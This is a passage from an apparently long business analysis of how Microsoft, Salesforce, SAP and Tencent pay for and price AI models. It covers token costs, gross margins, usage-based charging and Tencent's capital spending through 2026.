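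About 90% of requests from Copilot users use an automatic mode, in which Microsoft's software picks a model based on quality, speed and cost. Microsoft can therefore save money by using a cheap model for routine requests, even if that model isn't the best at anything, and sending harder requests to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Microsoft still sells a lot that depends on frontier models. Revenue from Foundry, its service for building AI applications, more than tripled over the year to September 2026. Nadella credited big advances in OpenAI's models for part of the latest growth, and Hood said customers had paid more per token than she expected. Revenue from open-weight models, which customers can also download through Foundry, grew tenfold, though Microsoft did not give the amount.

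Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models ends in 2032. If customers still pay extra for the newest models then, Microsoft will have to buy them on whatever terms their developers offer or spend enough to build its own.

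## Salesforce and SAP: buying models by use

Unlike Microsoft, most software companies have no long-term right to a developer's models and pay for them by the token. Salesforce, an American company, sells software that sales, marketing and customer-service staff use to track customers. SAP, Europe's largest software maker, sells enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which big companies use to run their finances, staff records and supply chains. Both now sell AI agents that work inside their software, and neither trains frontier models.

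### What AI does to a subscription

Business-software firms usually charge a fee for each user, or seat. Writing the software is expensive, but serving one more user costs very little. In the year to January 2026, Salesforce took in $39.4 billion from subscriptions and support and spent $6.8 billion providing them, according to Salesforce's *RPO Exceeds $72B, Up 14% Y/Y; $15B OCF* (2026). That is a gross margin of 83%. Customers mostly pay a year in advance, so the business needs little outside funding. Its largest cost is sales and marketing, on which it spent $14.3 billion that year, 24 times its capital expenditure.

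AI changes this because every request costs the seller money for tokens or chips. These payments count as cost of sales, so they reduce gross margin.

The table is based on a hypothetical subscription at $100 a month, with costs in roughly the same proportions as Salesforce's. It shows the effect of adding AI features that use $5 of tokens a month, and then $25.

| $ per user per month | No AI | $5 of tokens | $25 of tokens |
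| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hosting and support | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Tokens | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Gross profit | 83 | 78 | 58 |
| Sales, research and administration | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Operating profit | 25 | 20 | 0 |

If the seller spends $5 on tokens, it loses a fifth of its operating profit, and if it spends $25, it loses all of it. If it charged $50 extra for the $25 of tokens, its operating profit would double to $50, but its gross margin would fall from 83% to 72%. Investors who value software companies for their high margins might dislike the lower margin, even though the company would earn more.

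AI use also varies widely between users, which an average doesn't show. If nine users in ten cost $1 a month and the tenth costs $41, the average is $5, but the seller loses money on the tenth. A fixed price per user attracts the customers who will use the most.

### What the two firms spend

Salesforce's capital expenditure was $594 million in the year to January 2026, or 1.4% of its $41.5 billion revenue, and the company expects about 1.5% in the current year. SAP's capital expenditure was about €0.8 billion in 2024, a little over 2% of revenue. SAP sells some plain computing capacity, but this brought in only €56 million of its €6.7 billion cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and was shrinking by 27% a year, according to 鲍 (2026), *欧洲最大软件公司SAP三季度营收首破100亿欧元*.

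Salesforce's best-known AI bill is for its own programmers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on the *All-In* podcast in May 2026 that the company would probably spend $300 million on Anthropic's models that year, almost all of it on coding (The Next Web, *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year*, 2026). Neither Salesforce nor Anthropic has confirmed the figure in official disclosures, and SAP has not published a comparable one. Salesforce has about 15,000 engineers (The American Bazaar, 2026), so the bill is about $20,000 per engineer. The total equals half of Salesforce's yearly capital expenditure and 5% of its research budget, where most of it probably belongs in the accounts. The bill depends on how many programmers Salesforce has and how they work, not on how many customers use its agents.

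Customers' own use looks cheaper. Salesforce had processed more than 19 trillion tokens by January 2026, five times its total a year earlier, so it processed about 15 trillion during that year. At $5 per million, Anthropic's price for text sent to its Claude Opus 4.7 model, those tokens would have cost about $76 million, or 1% of what Salesforce spent on providing its subscriptions. At $25 per million, the price for text the model wrote, they would have cost $380 million. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because much of the work ran on cheaper models.

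The accounts for the following six months are consistent with this. Salesforce's report for the period to July 2026, republished by OpenCapital, shows that the cost of subscriptions rose from 17.1% of subscription revenue to 18.6%. About 0.6 points of that rise came from writing off technology that Salesforce had acquired with other companies, which is unrelated to tokens. The remaining 0.8 points, about $350 million a year, also include the running costs of Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce bought in November 2025. According to *Salesforce postQ* (Saha, 2026), Salesforce's managers told analysts that AI work was not materially reducing gross margins, and these figures mostly support that claim. So far AI has cost Salesforce much closer to the $5 in the example than the $25.

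Salesforce has been much bolder in buying its own shares. In March 2026 it began a $25 billion share repurchase, and its debt rose from $14.5 billion to $39.5 billion in six months. The repurchase equals 42 years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, and at Epoch AI's prices the same money would have paid for about two thirds of a one-gigawatt data centre. Interest cost $473 million in the quarter to July, up from $67 million a year earlier, an increase larger than the whole year's Anthropic bill. Salesforce's managers evidently thought its shares were too cheap and were willing to borrow heavily to buy them.

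### Renting the reasoning, owning the routine

In early 2025 Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents, ran entirely on one rented model. Its token bill grew in step with traffic, according to Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models* (2026). The company considered passing the cost on to customers but thought that would delay the problem by a year at most. Instead, it found from records of its agents' activity that almost every request went through the same few steps, and adapted smaller open models to handle them.

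One of Salesforce's small models, HyperClassifier, works out what a customer wants and sends the request to the right agent. It is built from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Salesforce reports that it takes about 26 milliseconds, compared with 1,446 for a general frontier model, and recognises unsafe topics with 99% accuracy, compared with 95%. The company took these measurements itself on tasks it chose, so they don't show that small models would do as well elsewhere. Its other small models look for hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, screen answers for harmful content, rank search results and check whether an answer is based on the customer's own data.

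Salesforce's agents still rely on a frontier model for reasoning, but the company keeps the instructions, checks and data connections in its own software, so that it or its customers can replace the model without rebuilding the agent. Even so, Salesforce depends heavily on Anthropic in places. The 30 or more AI features it added in March 2026 to Slackbot, the assistant in its messaging service Slack, all run on Anthropic's Claude. Its engineers can also use Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, but the only large bill Benioff has described is Anthropic's.

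He also wants to reduce that bill. On the podcast he called for an "intermediary layer" that would send hard problems to Claude and simpler ones to cheaper models. If Salesforce moved a fifth of that $300 million of usage to models that cost a fifth as much, it would save $48 million a year.

SAP also offers customers models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, through a service called the generative AI hub. It builds or buys models only for making predictions from tables, such as lists of invoices or orders, which the large developers have neglected. In 2026 it bought Prior Labs, a German start-up that specialises in this. SAP stores enormous numbers of such tables for its customers, so it has more to gain from such a model than from another chatbot.

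### Benioff's and Klein's reasons

Benioff has compared language models to disk drives, parts that a company swaps for whichever is cheapest and best. Fortune (2025) reported in November that he was switching from ChatGPT to Google's new Gemini 3. On its blog, Salesforce calls models "increasingly commoditised" and mentions DeepSeek's R1 as one of many new models.

Switching models is harder for a company with thousands of agents than for one person, because the company has to test every agent again. Salesforce built its own layer around the models for this reason. Benioff's purchases suggest that he sees differences between models. He called Anthropic "awesome" on the podcast and was ready to pay it $300 million when much cheaper models were available for the same work. His view that models are interchangeable fits routine customer-service requests better than programming.

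Salesforce has also invested more than $300 million in Anthropic since 2023. By May 2026 it owned roughly 1% of the company, a stake worth about $3.8 billion at Anthropic's valuation then. If Anthropic can charge high prices for years, Salesforce will pay more for tokens, but its Anthropic shares will gain value.

Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, made a similar argument about Europe. In 2025, when European governments wanted to build large AI data centres to catch up with the United States, he publicly doubted that Europe needed more of them. He thought it would do better to apply AI in industries where it was already strong, such as carmaking and chemicals. SAP would benefit, because such manufacturers are its customers and would probably run the AI on data in its systems. But Klein's argument depends on Europeans being able to rent enough computing capacity from others, and by 2026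 Microsoft was turning some customers away because it didn't have enough.

### What they think protects them

Both companies expect to keep their customers even if anyone can buy the same models, because the models need things that only the business software has.

An AI agent most obviously needs data. It can't answer a question about a late delivery unless it can see the order, the customer's history and the contract. It also needs permissions. A sales representative may see only her own accounts while her manager sees the whole region, and a company that gave an agent a plain copy of the database would have to recreate all those rules. An agent also needs the company's workflows, which are the set steps for doing its work, such as getting a manager's approval for any discount above 20%.

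Salesforce used this argument when it announced ChatGPTforce in December 2026. The add-on lets staff update sales records from inside ChatGPT, as similar add-ons already did for Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Desiree Motamedi, who runs product marketing at Salesforce, said customers' existing permissions, workflows and controls "carry through" (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

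Contracts with customers give the companies time. At the end of July 2026 Salesforce had $66.3 billion of revenue under contract that it had not yet earned, equal to about 17 months of sales. Salesforce can also use its terms to limit what rivals do with customers' data. In 2025 it changed Slack's rules to stop other companies' software from copying messages in bulk. But customers may come to resent such limits, since they regard the data as theirs.

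The coding agents that Benioff is enthusiastic about also expose a weakness in this approach. "Everything's going to be cheaper to make," he said of Salesforce's own software (Quartz, 2026). The same is true for start-ups that want to compete with Salesforce and for customers who want to build a simple version themselves. Cheap coding does little to reproduce 20 years of a customer's records, but it makes approval steps and permission rules much easier to copy.

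### When the model does the software's job

A better assistant makes Apple's phones more valuable, whereas software sellers buy AI models as an input to their products, and those models may also become a substitute for what they sell.

This can happen in two ways. An agent can do the work of the people who used the software, so that the customer needs fewer seats. Benioff says, for example, that AI agents allowed Salesforce to shrink its own support department from 9,000 people to 5,000. Or staff can keep the software but ask ChatGPT or Claude instead of opening it. ChatGPTforce makes Salesforce more convenient but may encourage this. Salesforce would then still store the records, but the model developer would have the closer relationship with the user and could eventually offer to store the records too.

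SAP's shares fell about 16% on 29 January 2026 after its cloud backlog grew slightly less than investors had hoped. At almost the same time, Anthropic released add-ons that helped Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, with tasks in law, sales, finance and customer support. Shares in software companies and legal publishers fell sharply in the first days of February. The add-ons were mostly written instructions and connections to other programs, and could not replace a customer database. But investors saw them as a sign that a model developer meant to sell directly to office workers, who were the software companies' customers.

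The worry lasted for months. SAP's shares fell below €130 in July, then rose by more than half by late October, according to trend.at's *SAP wächst stark im Cloudbestand und wird optimistischer* (2026). Salesforce has found it harder to win investors back. In June its shares barely moved or slipped after good results because, according to Saha, investors worried about disruption from AI and slower growth in its older products. They fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on 2 December, when the company forecast less revenue for the next quarter than analysts expected.

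### Charging for work instead of users

If agents reduce the number of users, a company that charges per user needs another way to charge. Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation. In May 2025 it added Flex Credits, which customers spend at about 10 cents per agent action. SAP sells its more advanced AI features through AI units, which customers also spend as they use the features.

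Salesforce cut its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000. If a customer paying $100 a month for each support employee made the same cut, its monthly bill would fall from $900,000 to $500,000. At 10 cents an action, the seller would need 4 million paid actions a month to make up the difference, or 1,000 for each employee who left.

Whether the seller gains depends on the cost of tokens. Salesforce's totals imply that its agents use about 8,000 tokens for each completed task, which would cost four cents at $5 per million. If each action costs that much, the seller's gross profit falls from $747,000 a month to $655,000, although its revenue is unchanged. If cheaper models cut the cost to one cent, gross profit rises to $775,000. Salesforce therefore has a strong reason to replace the frontier model wherever a small one works well enough.

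Other sellers charge by result. The customer-service company Fin, which Salesforce bought in 2026 for $3.6 billion, became known for charging 99 cents for each question its agent resolved. The seller pays for failed attempts too. If each attempt costs 30 cents and two in three succeed, a resolved question costs 45 cents and leaves a gross margin of 55%. If nine in ten succeed, the cost falls to 33 cents and the margin rises to 66%. It can therefore be worthwhile for the seller to pay more for a better model, even if customers never know which model it uses.

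Usage charges still bring in a small part of Salesforce's revenue. Agentforce had annual recurring revenue of $800 million in January 2026, up 169% in a year but less than 2% of the company's total. Benioff told analysts in December that per-user licences, or seats, were "durable".

### Are customers leaving?

Few customers seem to be leaving Salesforce. Over the year to July 2026 its attrition, the share of contract value that customers cancelled or cut, was about 8%, roughly the same as a year earlier. At that rate the average contract would last more than 12 years. Attrition reacts slowly, however, because customers can usually leave only when their contracts end. Salesforce has also been signing longer contracts, which Benioff presented as a sign of strength, but which would also delay the evidence if customers were having doubts.

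Growth figures show change sooner, but the purchase of Informatica inflates them. The table excludes Informatica's contribution, using the accounts above and Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026).

| Salesforce, 2026 | Revenue growth | Without Informatica |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February to April | 13% | 9% |
| May to July | 11% | 6% |
| August to October | 13% | 9% |

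Exchange rates added nearly two percentage points to growth in the first quarter, and smaller acquisitions, including Fin, probably helped in the third. Growth without Informatica was also about 9% in the previous financial year, so it has been fairly steady. The forecast of 8% to 10% growth that upset investors in December looks worse than it is, because Salesforce had owned Informatica for most of the same quarter a year earlier, so the acquisition no longer adds much to growth.

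Saha identifies weak spots in the data-charting tool Tableau and the software for marketing and online shops, and notes that renewals were weaker in the spring. Demand for large consulting projects also fell. Some of this may be because AI is taking over the work, and some may be because customers are moving money from software to AI, as IBM's customers did in June.

SAP's figures look stronger. Its cloud revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2026, to €6.7 billion, and the cloud revenue it has under contract for the next 12 months rose 28%, to €24.1 billion. But much of this comes from existing customers moving from software on their own machines to SAP's cloud, and a customer that resumed payments after financial trouble also helped. Total revenue, a fairer measure of how much more customers are spending, grew 13%. Even that growth is hard to reconcile with companies abandoning SAP for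 AI agents. SAP may also be harder to replace, because companies can't accept occasional errors in their accounts as they can occasional poor answers to customers.

Clear cases of AI replacing business software are rare. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that is enthusiastic about AI, announced in 2024 that it had stopped using Salesforce, and many people took this as proof that such replacement was possible. Its chief executive later said the company had moved its data into other systems, some of them built in-house, and had not replaced Salesforce with a language model. He doubted that many companies would do the same.

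Salesforce is nevertheless spending heavily on acquisitions in case agents from other companies win its customers. Besides Fin, it agreed in the autumn of 2026 to buy Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion, and the marketing-software company Braze for about $5.6 billion. The three purchases total $11.9 billion, 20 times its capital expenditure in its last full financial year.

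## Tencent: restraint by choice or by chip shortage?

Tencent is a Chinese company that runs the messaging app WeChat, which has more than 1.4 billion users, and makes some of the world's most popular video games. Its capital expenditure fell for most of 2025, while American companies were raising theirs. Unlike Salesforce or SAP, Tencent had planned to spend more, and its managers blamed a chip shortage. Its heavy spending in 2026 helps to show how much of the earlier restraint was by choice.

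### From 7% of revenue to 39%

In March 2025 Tencent planned to spend a low-teens percentage of that year's revenue on capital expenditure, according to Fortune (2025). Morningstar (2025) put this at about 90 billion yuan ($12.5 billion), which would have been 12% of Tencent's actual 2025 revenue. In November the finance chief, John Lo, told analysts that spending would be below the planned range but above the 2024 figure. Capital expenditure for 2025 came to 79.2 billion yuan, or 10.5% of revenue, compared with 76.8 billion yuan, or 11.6%, the year before.

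The table draws on Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) and *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), its results for the third quarter of 2026. The split between the first two quarters of 2025 comes from *Tencent beats expectations with 15% revenue growth, AI investments paying off*.

| Billion yuan | Revenue | Capital expenditure | Share of revenue |
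| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October to December 2024 | 172.4 | 36.6 | 21% |
| January to March 2025 | 180.0 | 27.5 | 15% |
| April to June 2025 | 184.5 | 19.1 | 10% |
| July to September 2025 | 192.9 | 13.0 | 7% |
| October to December 2025 | 194.4 | 19.6 | 10% |
| January to March 2026 | 196.5 | 31.9 | 16% |
| April to June 2026 | 204.8 | 52.8 | 26% |
| July to September 2026 | 207.3 | 81.4 | 39% |

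The latest share is almost the same as Alphabet's 40%, although Alphabet spends about four times as much in dollars.

James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said in November 2026 that the company's cash payments for capital expenditure had peaked and would stay near that level through 2027, then probably fall (Yicai Global, *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, 2026). These payments were 65.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. They can differ from the capital expenditure in the table because Tencent usually has 60 days to pay its server suppliers. Four quarters at that rate would total about 260 billion yuan ($39 billion), or 31% of revenue at the current pace.

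### What the shortage held back

American export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply, but in April 2025 the American government began to require a licence for that too. Tencent and other Chinese companies had already stockpiled billions of dollars' worth, according to Nikkei Asia's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”*. The investment-research firm Dolphin Research thinks this stockpiling may explain Tencent's high spending in the first quarter. The American government relented on the H20 that summer, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it, so American rules were not the only limit on supply.

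Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said in May 2025 that the company was rationing its chips, with advertising and content recommendation first because they brought immediate returns. Training models came next, and renting chips to cloud customers came last. Lau expected the stock of high-end chips to last for several more generations of models, since Tencent was getting good results from smaller groups of chips. He also thought better software could effectively double Tencent's inference capacity, and that many applications could use small models.

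On Tencent's earnings call in November 2025, an analyst asked whether the lower spending reflected chip supply, a new strategy or lower expectations of demand. "It is indeed a change in terms of the AI chip availability," Lau replied. But he had told another analyst on the same call that Tencent had enough chips for its own use, and that the shortage was limiting only its cloud sales. Both answers can be true, because Tencent was short of chips to rent out, a use it had already made its lowest priority.

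Investors had some reason to doubt that a chip shortage explained Tencent's low spending, because that explanation is more flattering than a lack of ideas. But Lau's account is supported by Tencent's cloud business, where demand was growing and the company was turning some of it away. Tencent could have afforded more chips. It ended 2025 with 107.1 billion yuan more in cash and deposits than it owed, and it spent about 73 billion yuan that year on its own shares, nearly as much as on capital expenditure.

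The shortage explains only part of Tencent's restraint. Actual spending in 2025 was about 11 billion yuan below Morningstar's reading of the plan. If Tencent had kept spending at the rate of late 2024, it would have spent 146 billion yuan, or 56 billion more than planned. By this measure, Tencent had decided on most of the restraint before the American government restricted the H20. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the planned restraint, because Tencent bought an unusually large number of chips in late 2024. Tencent may also have taken the export controls already in force into account when it made the plan.

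### Alibaba under the same rules

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud company, faced the same export controls but planned to spend more. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. That was roughly 13% of its revenue, close to Tencent's 12%. But some of Alibaba's retail businesses have thin margins, so the same share of revenue was a heavier burden. Morningstar considered Tencent's plan more measured and focused on returns.

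Alibaba reported capital expenditure of about 39 billion yuan in the spring quarter of 2025 and 32 billion in the summer quarter, compared with 19 billion and 13 billion at Tencent. Spending fell at both companies, which suggests chips were scarce for everyone. But Alibaba still spent more than twice as much as Tencent in the summer. So it was possible to spend much more under the same rules, at least for a company with different plans and suppliers.

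Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business, so customers pay it directly for extra computing capacity, while Tencent rented out only the capacity it could spare. Alibaba also designs some of its own AI chips.

### Earning from AI without renting out chips

Advertising gives the clearest evidence that Tencent can profit from AI without selling computing. Its advertising revenue rose 21% in the third quarter of 2025, to 36.2 billion yuan. Mitchell attributed about ten percentage points of that growth, worth about 3 billion yuan, to higher prices for advertisements. He credited the higher prices mainly to AI, which matched advertisements to people better, and partly to advertisements that lead straight to a purchase inside WeChat. Tencent owns the app, the advertising system and the shops, so it can keep much of this gain.

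AI's contribution to games is harder to measure. Tencent uses AI to produce game content faster and to market its games, and its domestic games revenue grew 18% in 2025. But the company attributes that growth to particular titles, especially the new shooting game Delta Force, and does not estimate how much AI added.

Renting out computing earned Tencent little by comparison. KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* puts the cloud business's adjusted operating profit at 5 billion yuan in 2025. That was less than 2% of the company's total, which helps to explain why Tencent could put cloud customers last.

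WeChat may eventually offer a larger opportunity. Tencent is still testing an assistant called Xiaowei inside the app, where people already chat, shop and pay. *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (郑, 2026) reports that Xiaowei had 30 million daily users by November 2026. Managers hope it will raise WeChat's existing revenue, which they put at hundreds of billions of yuan a year, by 10% or 20%. A 10% increase on 300 billion yuan, for example, would add 30 billion a year. Xiaowei runs on a specialised model that is cheap to use, and Tencent expects that serving every WeChat user would still cost less per quarter than its Yuanbao chatbot did in early 2026.

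### Hunyuan and DeepSeek together

Early in 2025 Tencent added DeepSeek's open-weight model to Yuanbao, which had been losing ground to rivals, and kept training its own Hunyuan models. Tencent's founder and chief executive, Pony Ma, compared this to the company's games business, where it publishes other studios' titles alongside its own. "We admire DeepSeek's openness and efficiency," he said, quoted in Jiemian's *Tencent reports robust 2024 results with strong Q4, doubling down on AI*.

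With DeepSeek, Tencent could offer a strong assistant while Hunyuan caught up, with less pressure to rush its own training. But a free model that attracts more users can increase the need for chips, and inference was already the main reason for Tencent's large chip purchases in late 2024.

In November 2025 Lau said that no Chinese model was decisively better than the others and that Tencent was not really behind. Tencent was nevertheless hiring researchers and rebuilding the systems it used to train Hunyuan. According to TechWeb's *腾讯Q2财报* (2026), use of a later version, Hy3, in its first week was more than 68 times that of the model before it. In November 2026 Tencent released Hy4, which ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a test of AI agents. Tencent has therefore become less dependent on DeepSeek, but at a much higher cost.

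### Why spending jumped in 2026

When Tencent promised in March 2026 to raise capital expenditure, it said that export restrictions had held back its 2025 plans, according to Reuters' *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (2026). The evidence suggests, however, that a new supply of American chips did not cause the increase. In November 2026 Lau said that less advanced computing was available to Chinese companies, whether they rented or built it overseas, and warned that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result.

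Chinese chips had become more useful, however. Mitchell said they now ran efficient models such as Hy4 flash, a cheaper version of Hy4, much faster than Tencent had expected a year earlier, and that Tencent was adding capacity through Chinese suppliers. Better supply also fits Tencent's shift during 2026 towards giving cloud customers more computing, through rented chips and access to models. Its cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter. Tencent has not disclosed how much it spent on Chinese chips. Equipment prices were also high, so part of the rise in spending did not add computing capacity.

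Tencent also had more uses for the chips. AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings* reports that second-quarter spending supported improvements to Hunyuan, AI features in WeChat, the cloud business, and two agents, CodeBuddy for programming and WorkBuddy for office work. By November more than 10 million people were using WorkBuddy each day, and it was processing over 100 trillion tokens a day, which means it handles as many tokens in four hours as Salesforce's agents did in about a year.

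WorkBuddy's annualised revenue had risen fivefold between the second and third quarters to more than $500 million, or only about 1.4 cents per million tokens. Agents read the same text many times, and repeated text is cheap to process, but Tencent is clearly selling this computing for very little or giving much of it away. If each million tokens cost ten cents to process, WorkBuddy would cost about $3.7 billion a year to run.

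A company accepts such terms when it is afraid of losing users. Yicai, the business news service that published 郑's report, also summarised an article that Tencent published two days before its results. In the article, Tencent described AI as a matter of survival and warned that companies that did not invest in it would be overturned. Mitchell and Lau had spoken far more calmly a year earlier.

Lau expects equipment to be much cheaper in 2028 and computing efficiency to double every year. Those are good reasons to wait, as Microsoft did in early 2025. Tencent is buying at the high price anyway, which also suggests that it now expects to lose more by being late than it would save by waiting.

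Better Chinese chips, competition and growing use of Tencent's own agents probably all contributed to the jump in spending, though the available figures are not enough to separate their effects. Still, the jump suggests that the low spending of 2025 was not a settled strategy. Tencent had planned to spend cautiously that year, and the chip shortage reduced its spending further. Once it had more chips and more uses for them, it spent nearly as large a share of its revenue as Alphabet.

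### What the jump costs

In March 2026 Tencent said it would more than double its spending on new AI products, from 18 billion yuan in 2025. Lau called this "upfront investments required to build the necessary foundation", as quoted in Yicai Global's *Tencent to Double AI Spending*. Tencent also warned that it might buy back fewer shares, according to Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans)* (2026).

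The new products reduced adjusted operating profit by about 15 billion yuan in the third quarter. Adjusted operating profit fell 6% from a year earlier, to 68.1 billion yuan, but would have risen 8% without these products. Advertising revenue rose 19%, but the gross margin on advertising fell from 57% to 52%. Tencent attributed the fall to AI running costs and the cost of short dramas.

Tencent's free cash flow fell from 58.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to minus 13.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It was negative again in the third, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%*. Much of the outflow was advance payment for computing. Without those payments, free cash flow would have been 37.6 billion yuan in the second quarter and 16.9 billion in the third, the latter according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026). Tencent went from 146.9 billion yuan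 of net cash at the end of March to 13.7 billion of net debt at the end of September, partly because it also paid 41.6 billion yuan in dividends.

Lau expects Tencent's finances to improve markedly in 2028, when it can use its new data centres and spend less on building more. That is plausible for cash flow but less certain for profit. If Tencent spends 65 billion yuan a quarter until the end of 2027 and the equipment lasts five years, those five quarters of spending will add about 16 billion yuan to depreciation each quarter in 2028. Its depreciation of property and equipment is now 12 billion yuan a quarter. Profits will therefore improve only if Tencent's AI products earn much more by 2028 than they do now.
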